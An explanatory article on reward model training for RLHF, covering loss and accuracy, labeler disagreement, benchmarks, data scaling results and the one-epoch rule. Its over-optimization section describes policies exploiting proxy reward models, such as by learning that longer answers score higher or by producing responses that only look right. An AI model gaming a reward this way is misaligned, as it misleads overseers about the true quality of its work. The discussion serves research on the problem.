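# Data efficiency and overfitting in reward model training

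## What a reward model learns and how its errors are measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models train it on human judgments and then use its scores in place of human judgments, because a network can rate far more responses than people can. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that helped turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Human judgments are expensive. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, puts one of the smaller contracts for them at roughly $500,000. At that price, a buyer wants to know how much the model learns from each judgment and when another round of training on the same judgments starts to do harm.

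### One comparison, from prompt to loss

Each data point is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a judge preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asks who the South African president is. One language model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The judge prefers the second answer.

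Judges often also record how strongly they prefer one response to the other. According to *Llama 2* (2023), judges for Meta's chat models chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Training commonly discards the grade and keeps only which response was preferred. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, and the label still carries information about which is less wrong.

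To learn from such labels, developers need a rule that turns scores into probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The model's probability that the judge will prefer one response to another is the logistic function of the first response's score minus the second's. The loss on a comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

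| Score gap (preferred response minus the other) | Probability given to the judge's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10.00 |

Only the gaps between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Widening a gap always lowers the loss a little further but never to zero, so training keeps pushing the gap wider.

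Developers build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. Liu and colleagues show that if the rest of the network stays fixed, training the new layer is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' internal features. Meta's LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features. When there are fewer comparisons than features, the last layer alone can usually fit every label perfectly, including the mistaken ones, and in practice training also adjusts the billions of parameters in the layers below. A perfect fit to the training comparisons is therefore almost no evidence that a reward model is good.

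### Using the scores

The language model that developers want to improve is the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (typically one called PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with summaries of Reddit posts. They did not use the raw score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. They used

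r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become 20 times likelier to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with their β of 0.05 the summary loses 0.15 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

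Best-of-N is simpler than reinforcement learning. It samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. It still shifts the distribution of responses, with a KL divergence from the original of log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000, and only 10 for N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning shifts the distribution much further. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

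### Accuracy and loss

To test a reward model, developers hold back some comparisons from training. Validation accuracy is the share of these in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Validation loss is the average loss on the same comparisons. The two measures often don't improve or worsen together.

Early in training, a reward model might rank 75 of 100 held-out comparisons correctly, each with a gap of 1, and 25 incorrectly, each with a gap of −1. Its accuracy is 75% and its average loss is 0.56. After more training, the 75 correct gaps have grown to 2 and 20 of the incorrect ones are still −1, but the other 5 have fallen to −10. Accuracy is still 75%, but the average loss has risen to 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every comparison even odds. Those 5 comparisons account for more than half of the loss.

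Image classifiers, which train on a closely related loss, show the same pattern in practice. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reports on one trained for nine epochs (full passes over the training data). Validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13. Between epochs 6 and 9, training loss fell by more than 60%, while validation accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 73.6%.

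Networks become overconfident because the training loss never reaches zero, so training keeps raising their confidence even when every answer is right. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), a network classified every training image correctly by epoch 300, but the number of images in its highest confidence band kept growing until epoch 350. Confidence also rises on new cases, including those the network gets wrong. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) splits the validation loss into a part that reflects how well the network separates the classes and a part that reflects misplaced confidence. Only the second part grew during overfitting.

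Stretching all scores by the same factor doesn't change the result of best-of-N, because the same response still comes first. In reinforcement learning, it makes the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward. But stretching is rarely uniform, and a poor response whose score has risen sharply will outscore any number of good ones. Validation accuracy counts that error the same as one where the poor response wins by a tiny margin.

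### The ceiling set by disagreement

If seven in ten judges would prefer response A, a reward model can match at most 70% of the labels, no matter how much data it is trained on. It reaches that limit by ranking A first.

Two labelers in the project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 72% of the time. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach on such labels depends on how the disagreement is spread over the comparisons. If every comparison were equally contentious, 72% agreement would imply a majority of about 83% on each, and a model that always sided with the majority would match about 83% of labels. If 44% of comparisons were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, agreement would again be 72%, but the model would match only 72% of labels. Provided labelers judge independently, the maximum accuracy lies between these two figures. The majority vote of three labelers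 agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. The team still mostly collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

Estimating the ceiling directly requires several votes on each pair. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs. On average, 74.1% of a panel sided with its majority, and they used this figure as the ceiling for predicting a single rater. Their small trained model reached 61.1%. The ceiling is probably too high, since five people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 69%.

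Some comparisons are also harder than others. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* was right on 80.7% of the pairs that judges had marked "significantly better", 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs, and 54.7% of near-ties, which is hardly above chance. Human annotators also agreed more often on the more distinct pairs. The overall accuracy of 63.2% therefore depends on the mix of pairs in the test set, and it would rise if the set held more easy pairs, even if the model stayed the same.

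Not all disagreement is error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record stable preferences, some record preferences that the task's wording or setting helped create, and some record no preference at all. A majority vote counts all three kinds of label the same way.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

One way around the ceiling is to test on comparisons with a defensible right answer. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) noted in *RewardBench* that disagreement caps accuracy on older preference test sets at 60 to 70%. They assembled prompts with one better and one worse response, where the difference is subtle but checkable, such as a bug in the code, a wrong fact, or an answer to a slightly different question. The reward model scores each response separately and is correct if the better one scores higher, so random scores would earn 50%. The items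 cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and older preference sets count at half weight in the total.

Scores on RewardBench quickly approached the maximum. The best model in the original paper scored 89.0, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a 70-billion-parameter model from INF Tech at 95.0. Leakage was also a concern, since another developer, Skywork, had to remove 4,957 pairs from a training set because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

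Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) responded with *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Most items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the correct one must outscore all three, which lowers the random baseline from 50% to 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model must score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one, and it earns further credit if the score gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers.

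Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first version, and the INF Tech model drops from 95.0 to 76.5. The four-way format explains only part of this drop, and the rest must come from harder material. A model that gets 5% of pairwise comparisons wrong would get at most 15% of four-way choices wrong if the three wrong responses were no harder to reject, so the format alone would have left the INF Tech model at 85 or above. Scores still had some room to rise by June 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong open reward model.

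How well a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts downstream performance depends on how the model is used. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the score and the results of best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The link was weaker with reinforcement learning. In 17 runs, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Identifying checkably correct answers is also different from matching human preferences. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 73.1 on RewardBench 2, but in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) it agreed with human votes on English prompts only 61.7% of the time.

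### Overfitting and over-optimization

A reward model overfits when its fit to the training comparisons improves while its predictions on new comparisons get worse. This can be detected without a policy. Over-optimization appears only when someone optimizes a policy against the reward model. The learned reward keeps rising, while the true quality of the responses rises for a time and then falls.

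Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human judges. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries by the labelers' judgment. With more optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with those preferences.

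Overfitting and over-optimization seem slightly harder to separate than Lambert suggests in *Over Optimization*, which says that an overfitted model fails to generalize, whereas in over-optimization the metric "was never quite right". Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on responses among which longer ones happen to be better. The model learns that length is good and predicts new comparisons of the same kind well, so by the usual test it has not overfitted. But when the policy starts writing answers longer than any in the data, length stops indicating quality. The reward model then also fails to generalize, but to responses that no held-out comparison contained.

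It is unsettled whether a reward model's validation loss predicts how well it holds up under optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that, among small reward models of the same size, the one with the highest validation loss avoided over-optimization while others with lower losses did not. The two results are compatible because the losses in that group differed only slightly, and large differences may be predictive even if small ones are not.

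### Simulated judges

Tracking how true quality rises and falls takes more human judgments than most researchers can pay for. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained earlier for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against a proxy and measured the gold score at every stage, at almost no cost.

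Under best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it in a new run up to N = 60,000.

The simulation measures the gap between the proxy and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. A judge may pick a response that merely looks right, and a policy can learn to exploit that even if the reward model copies the judge perfectly. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The gold model's labels are also perfectly consistent, so they don't limit the proxy's accuracy as human labels would, and the proxy may seem to need fewer comparisons than it would with people. Both models descend from GPT-3 and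 may share errors that a human judge would not make. The gold model also gives every response a definite score, even in pairs where a person would have no preference until asked.

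## How accuracy grew with data in OpenAI's summarization experiment

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues made the first clear measurement of how extra human labels affect a reward model, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and about 64,000 comparisons from paid labelers and measured validation accuracy. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single human labeler.

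The reward models trained for one epoch in batches of 64, so even 64,000 comparisons gave only about 1,000 updates. Results also varied with the order of the data and the random starting values of the score layer, so the team usually trained between 3 and 10 copies of a reward model and kept the one that did best on part of the validation set. Doubling the data raised accuracy by only about a point, and this variation could easily hide that gain in a comparison of two single runs.

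### What the slopes add up to

Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, which is three doublings, adds about 3.3 points of accuracy. Going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which is about 6.3 doublings, adds about 11. Model size accounts for most of the improvement partly because the team varied it by a factor of 81, against a factor of 8 for data. But each doubling also adds more for model size than for data. At these rates, doubling the model's size adds as much accuracy as roughly tripling the number of comparisons. A developer who already had a larger pretrained model would have done well to use it before buying more labels, if they could spare the extra computation for every score.

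Because the gain per doubling is constant, each additional point requires more data than the last. The first doubling took 8,000 new comparisons and the third took 32,000, yet each added 1.1 points. At that rate, another five points would take about four and a half more doublings, or roughly 1.5 million comparisons in total.

Even so, labels of middling quality were useful. Accuracy fell when the team removed comparisons on which the labeler had expressed low confidence, although those labels helped less than confident ones did. Removing the labels of those who agreed least with the researchers did not improve accuracy either.

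The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because disagreement among the labelers limits accuracy to somewhere between 72% and about 83%. Suppose the limit is 80%, and a model improves from 66.7% to 70% over the three doublings. A straight line that rises 1.1 points per doubling fits those endpoints, but so does a curve on which each doubling removes about 9% of the remaining distance to the limit. The curve gives successive gains of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 points, which would be hard to distinguish from a constant 1.1 in an experiment of this size. Ten doublings later, at 65 million comparisons, the straight line reaches 81%, which is above the limit, while the curve reaches only 76%. The figure of 1.1 points is therefore a poor basis for predictions far beyond the range of 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, though it describes that range fairly well.

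### Public votes in place of paid labels

Researchers at Anthropic looked for a way to manage with fewer labels. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage of training between ordinary language-model pretraining and the human comparisons. They called it preference model pretraining ("preference model" is another name for a reward model). The data came from websites whose users had already done the ranking:

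- 5.8 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, ranked by votes and by whether the asker had accepted the answer
- 1.1 million pairs from Reddit discussions, ranked by votes
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism

The team then fine-tuned on seven smaller tasks, including choosing between Stiennon's summaries. With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models above roughly a billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. We would expect this smaller gain if models learn some of the same things from forum votes and paid labels.

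The format of the pretraining data affected accuracy after fine-tuning. The obvious method is to train the model to score the better answer above the worse one. Askell and colleagues instead made two copies of each answer, one tagged "good" and one tagged "bad". The model learned to score the "good" copy higher if the answer was the better one, and the "bad" copy higher if it was the worse one. This discards the finer ranking, yet it raised accuracy by an average of 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

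Their explanation is that a model that has learned one website's detailed ranking must unlearn it when the new task ranks things differently. They tested this with an invented ranking of 676 symbols. Pretraining on a slightly shuffled version of the ranking helped the model learn the true one from fewer examples, but pretraining on a heavily shuffled version was worse than no pretraining. So pretraining on public rankings can reduce the number of human labels a developer needs, but it may increase that number if the rankings conflict badly enough with the judges' preferences.

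### Anthropic's curves

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used this pretraining before fine-tuning on a larger human-labeled collection. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate sessions designed to provoke bad behavior, they chose the more harmful reply. The main dataset held 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The team later collected another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from policies it updated about once a week.

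The reward models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Because the team trained for one epoch at a fixed learning rate, a model's accuracy partway through a run shows roughly what a smaller dataset would have achieved. Accuracy rose approximately in line with the logarithm of the data and of the model size. For the helpfulness data the team fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000),

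where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds about 1.0 point and doubling the model about 0.5. In base 10, the gains are about 0.5 and 0.2. Whichever it is, a doubling of data is worth about twice as much as a doubling of the model, which is the reverse of OpenAI's result. It isn't clear why.

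The formula works only for helpfulness. Accuracy was less regular on the mixture of helpful and harmless data, and Stiennon's summaries were even harder to fit. When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on those summaries, the curves changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest this may be related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries, which had about 6 billion parameters. OpenAI's slopes of 1.1 and 1.8 may therefore depend on its models as well as its data.

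### Llama 2's curves

Meta's 2023 collection for *Llama 2* was about ten times as large as Anthropic's. Annotators delivered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches, the first with 5,561 and the last with 249,356, so the collection doubled eight times after the first batch. Meta fine-tuned reward models of several sizes on the dataset as it grew and found that accuracy kept improving, and that larger models were more accurate at any given amount of data. Meta concluded that performance had "not yet plateaued" and that more annotation would improve it further.

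They gave no figure for the gain per doubling, and a chart of accuracy by batch is easy to misread. The last four batches added 778,000 comparisons, but this only slightly more than doubled the total. If each doubling brings the same gain, the improvement from one batch to the next will shrink even when the data is fine and accuracy isn't close to its limit.

Despite all this data, Meta's helpfulness model reached only 63.2% accuracy on Meta's own test set. Anthropic's formula gives about 72% for a large model trained on 80,000 comparisons.

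### Why the slopes are not comparable

Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the test sets. The same Meta model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries and 80.0% on a Stanford dataset built from Reddit votes. Its training mix included public preference data, which will have helped, but with a 17-point spread for a single model, accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

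The slopes have the same problem. If doubling the data adds 2 points of accuracy on clear-cut pairs and none on near-ties, the same model will gain 1.6 points on a test set with 20% near-ties but only 1.0 on one with 50%. Meta's share of near-ties grew over time because its chat models improved, and two good answers are harder to tell apart. The prompts also seem to have become harder. Bai and colleagues likewise found that their reward models' accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses had high scores. They also left out comparisons with the weakest stated preference, whereas Meta included near-ties in its tests.

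OpenAI's labelers agreed with the researchers on about 73% of comparisons, while Anthropic's crowdworkers, whom the company did not select for agreement, did so on about 63%.

Meta also gathered each new batch of comparisons using responses from its latest chat models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it trained on. Meta's curve therefore mixes the effects of having more comparisons and having more recent ones. OpenAI's experiment varied the amount of data drawn from one collection, which comes closer to isolating the effect of quantity.

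Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, removed some of these differences by running the same data-doubling test on four public datasets, but the slopes still varied. The slope was steepest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where a doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points on average, depending on the model. On all four datasets, models with 7 billion parameters gained less per doubling than smaller ones did, so a single slope for all model sizes, such as OpenAI's, is at best an average.

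These gains were on held-out comparisons from the same dataset as the training data. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. SafeRLHF gave the best safety results at every sample size, and 10,000 of its comparisons outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) are more positive about quantity in *Does RLHF Scale?*, but they too found that diversity matters as well as volume.

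### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Alibaba's Qwen team took up preference pretraining again on a larger scale. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once, and followed the loss on 12 test sets. Whether more data helped depended on what the test asked for:

- On answers with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a fluent reply to a different question, the loss fell steadily at every model size.
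- On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The smallest model did not improve at all, and the 7-billion-parameter one got worse on some of the harder tests.
- On matters of taste, more data did not help at any size, and the loss sometimes rose. These tests included votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots.

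Length explains part of the failure on the taste tests. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy stayed about level on the first kind and rose on the second. The model was learning not to rely on length, while some of the judges in the taste tests still favored long answers. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. More training data still did not improve the results, and they do not settle why.

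They also fine-tuned their models on three preference datasets of very different sizes. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's style-corrected accuracy without and with the forum pretraining.

| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena votes: without → with | RewardBench reasoning: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3 → 64.9 | 88.0 → 96.4 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 63.2 → 63.9 | 92.4 → 95.4 |
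| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 66.2 → 66.8 | 95.9 → 96.8 |

Forum pretraining helps most with the smallest dataset, as Askell and colleagues had found with older models. 7,000 pairs with forum pretraining beat 800,000 without it on reasoning but not on human votes, so forum data seems to substitute better for labels about correctness than for labels about taste. Without pretraining (the left-hand column), going from 7,000 pairs to 800,000, nearly seven doublings, added only 2.9 points, or about 0.4 per doubling. But the datasets differ in much more than size, so this doesn't cleanly measure the effect of quantity.

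*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) holds the amount of data fixed. It compares reward models that were each trained on 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended on how wide a score gap the training data produced between better and worse responses, and on how well the training comparisons connected to the kind of responses in the test. The Stanford Reddit data connected best, but UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy because they produced much wider gaps.

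Developers have also enlarged their datasets without hiring more judges. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on user feedback from ordinary chatbot conversations, and these models match or beat conventional ones. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after curation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures how the amount of data affects the chosen responses instead of accuracy, using 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons.

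*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a reward model to judge text about images without using human preference labels. The model learned to score a caption from the web above an altered copy, and its largest version matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on three benchmarks. When the researchers trained two versions on separate halves of the altered captions, the two tied on benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

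## InstructGPT and the rule of training for one epoch

Most of the reward models described so far trained on each comparison only once, even though the labels are expensive. The usual reference for this one-epoch rule is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained their reward model for one epoch and found that several epochs quickly overfit it, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss".

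The reward model had 6 billion parameters and was used to train policies of every size, including one with 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. The data covered about 33,000 prompts, and for each one a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. With 64 prompts in a batch, training took only about 500 updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network, started at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to a tenth of that by the end. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% or starting from a different version of the 6-billion-parameter network made little difference, but the number of epochs mattered a great deal. The team gave no loss figures for the longer runs and did not say whether accuracy worsened along with the loss.

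During the first epoch, every comparison is new to the reward model, so its loss on each one just before the update is a fair estimate of its loss on unseen comparisons from the same source. The model can lower this loss only by learning patterns that carry over between comparisons. In a second epoch, it can also lower its loss by memorizing particular responses and how they ranked.

### Nine responses, 36 pairs

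Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank responses because ranking yields comparisons faster than judging each pair separately. The labeler reads the prompt once, and a ranking of K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. At that rate, 33,000 prompts would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties.

When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated each as a separate data point, the reward model overfit within a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs across the run, so the model may get up to eight separate updates on the same text. One pass through the data is therefore closer to eight epochs for a ranking of nine, and to three for a ranking of four.

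The pairs also largely repeat one another's information. The top response wins all eight of its pairs, so once the network gives it a high score, for whatever reason, its remaining pairs come out right. Nine memorized scores are enough to reproduce all 36 labels. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, or about 2 to the power of 18.5, so a full ranking carries no more information than 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no judgments, about half of what the number of pairs suggests. A labeler who wrongly puts the worst response first creates eight wrong labels, and a shuffled run trains on each of them separately.

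The solution was to keep all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch. The network scores each response once, and the loss for the prompt is the average over its pairs:

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)),

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. All 36 labels now act together, before the network has changed in response to any of them. Take the response ranked fifth of nine, which beats four others and loses to four. If all the scores start out equal, its wins and losses cancel, and the loss pushes its score neither up nor down. In a shuffled run the same response would get four pushes up and four pushes down at different times, and each would be another chance for the network to fit the details of that one text.

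Validation accuracy and validation loss both improved greatly. Grouping also reduced computation, because the network scores each of the nine responses once, whereas processing the 36 pairs separately requires 72 scores. With four responses, the network computes four scores instead of 12.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of repetition. In a shuffled dataset, a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as one with four, whereas the averaged loss gives every prompt the same weight. Grouping also puts up to 2,304 pairs in a batch, which probably means fewer updates. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the improvement to ending the repetition, which is the most plausible explanation, but the other two changes may have contributed.

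### The shared network that failed

The one-epoch rule is older than InstructGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also trained their reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting, starting from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four texts, and the loss treated this as one four-way choice, in which the probability of the chosen text was its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. No response appeared twice within an epoch, so they did not run into the problem with shuffled pairs.

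They kept to the rule even when they collected new labels during reinforcement learning. In those runs, they trained the reward model once at the start and 19 more times along the way. Each time, they started again from the original language model with a new score layer and made one pass over all the labels collected so far. An early label could therefore be used in 20 trainings, but only once in each.

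The team could not get a single network to work as both policy and reward model. They wanted to combine the two because policy training might teach the network things that would help it judge, and a reward model that improved along with the policy might be harder for the policy to exploit. The two would also share much of their computation. But the team had at most 60,000 reward labels and 2 million policy episodes, each consisting of a prompt and a response. A network trained on equal numbers of both would pass over the labels about 33 times and overfit them. If it made only one pass over the labels, almost all of its training would be on the policy task, and its ability to judge would be hard to maintain.

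Ziegler and colleagues report this as a lesson from several failed attempts and give no measurements. Their experience shows that dozens of passes were too many for their labels, but it is little evidence about whether two or three would be.

### Evidence since InstructGPT

Training for one epoch became the standard, and Malik and colleagues count Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2 among the projects that followed it. They also point to newer reward models, including the first ones from Skywork, that were trained for two or more epochs with strong results, usually without a published test of that choice.

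The clearest support for the rule comes from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, which trained a reward model for its Command A language model in 2025. Performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data, and the company put this down to heavy memorization. It therefore trained in two stages:

- The first stage used about 4 million samples that Cohere considered lower in quality, with new labels from an ensemble of reward models. It ran for one epoch in batches of 1,024, with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵.
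- The second stage used about 350,000 high-quality samples, in batches of 16 and with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Their labels came from the strength of human preferences, from ensembles, or from a fixed value for the most trusted pairs. Where an ensemble contradicted the human annotators, the sample went to the first stage.

The first stage works out to about 3,900 updates, and a single pass through the second to about 21,900. So the good samples came last and received most of the updates, although each update was much smaller. Developers often repeat their best data to give it more weight, and this is a way to get a similar effect without repetition.

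Cohere also used probabilities as labels instead of plain wins and losses. Fixed labels were 0.999 for trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted ties. With a target of 0.999, the loss is lowest when the score gap is 6.9, and a wider gap raises it. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The finished model scored 92.7% on the first RewardBench. Cohere published no figures for the collapse and no comparison with a single-stage version, so the contribution of each measure is unknown.

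By contrast, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found little harm after five epochs. They were studying why reinforcement learning makes responses longer, and they trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets: 18,000 human judgments of long answers to questions (the WebGPT data), 40,000 synthetic dialogue comparisons, and 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes. They trained their main models until held-out accuracy stopped rising (early stopping), which usually took one or two epochs. For a separate analysis they trained for five, and they remark that accuracy had not fallen significantly even then.

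It is only a remark, and they did not use the five-epoch models to train policies. The test set for the human judgments had about 1,600 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. A drop of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed, though a collapse would have been visible.

Their analysis also suggests why accuracy held up. They averaged the score gap for each training pair over epochs 2 to 5, and most of the gaps were close to zero. When the model was confidently wrong about a training pair, it was nearly always because it favored the longer response and people had preferred the shorter one. A network that had memorized its labels would show wide gaps in the right direction. These models seem to have avoided overfitting because they had barely fitted their training data. On the WebGPT data, the standard model reached 61.5% held-out accuracy, compared with 55.7% for always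 choosing the longer answer.

### The epoch sweep in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, at learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. Most started from a version of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, that had been trained only on demonstrations. The training data was 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o (the Tulu mix), 80,000 curated pairs from Skywork, or both. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score for each combination of smaller base model and data, regardless of the number of epochs.

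| Base model | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after demonstrations | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

The 18 best models include some with 70 billion parameters, and eight of the 18 had trained for two epochs. Malik and colleagues conclude that training for more than one epoch can help in some cases.

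That conclusion is a little generous, because each of the 18 is the best of a set of runs that also differed in learning rate and random seed. If the number of epochs made no difference and the search had tried one, two and three equally often, an average of six of the 18 winners would have two epochs, and eight or more would have two epochs by chance over a fifth of the time. The count is good evidence that a second epoch did no serious harm to benchmark accuracy, but weak evidence that it helped.

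New comparisons helped more reliably than extra passes over the same data. In every row, training on both datasets beat training on the better single one, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. Training on only part of either dataset lowered the scores. The Tulu and Skywork mixes contain different kinds of data as well as different amounts, so some of the gain probably comes from variety, but extra passes over one dataset did not make up for leaving out the other.

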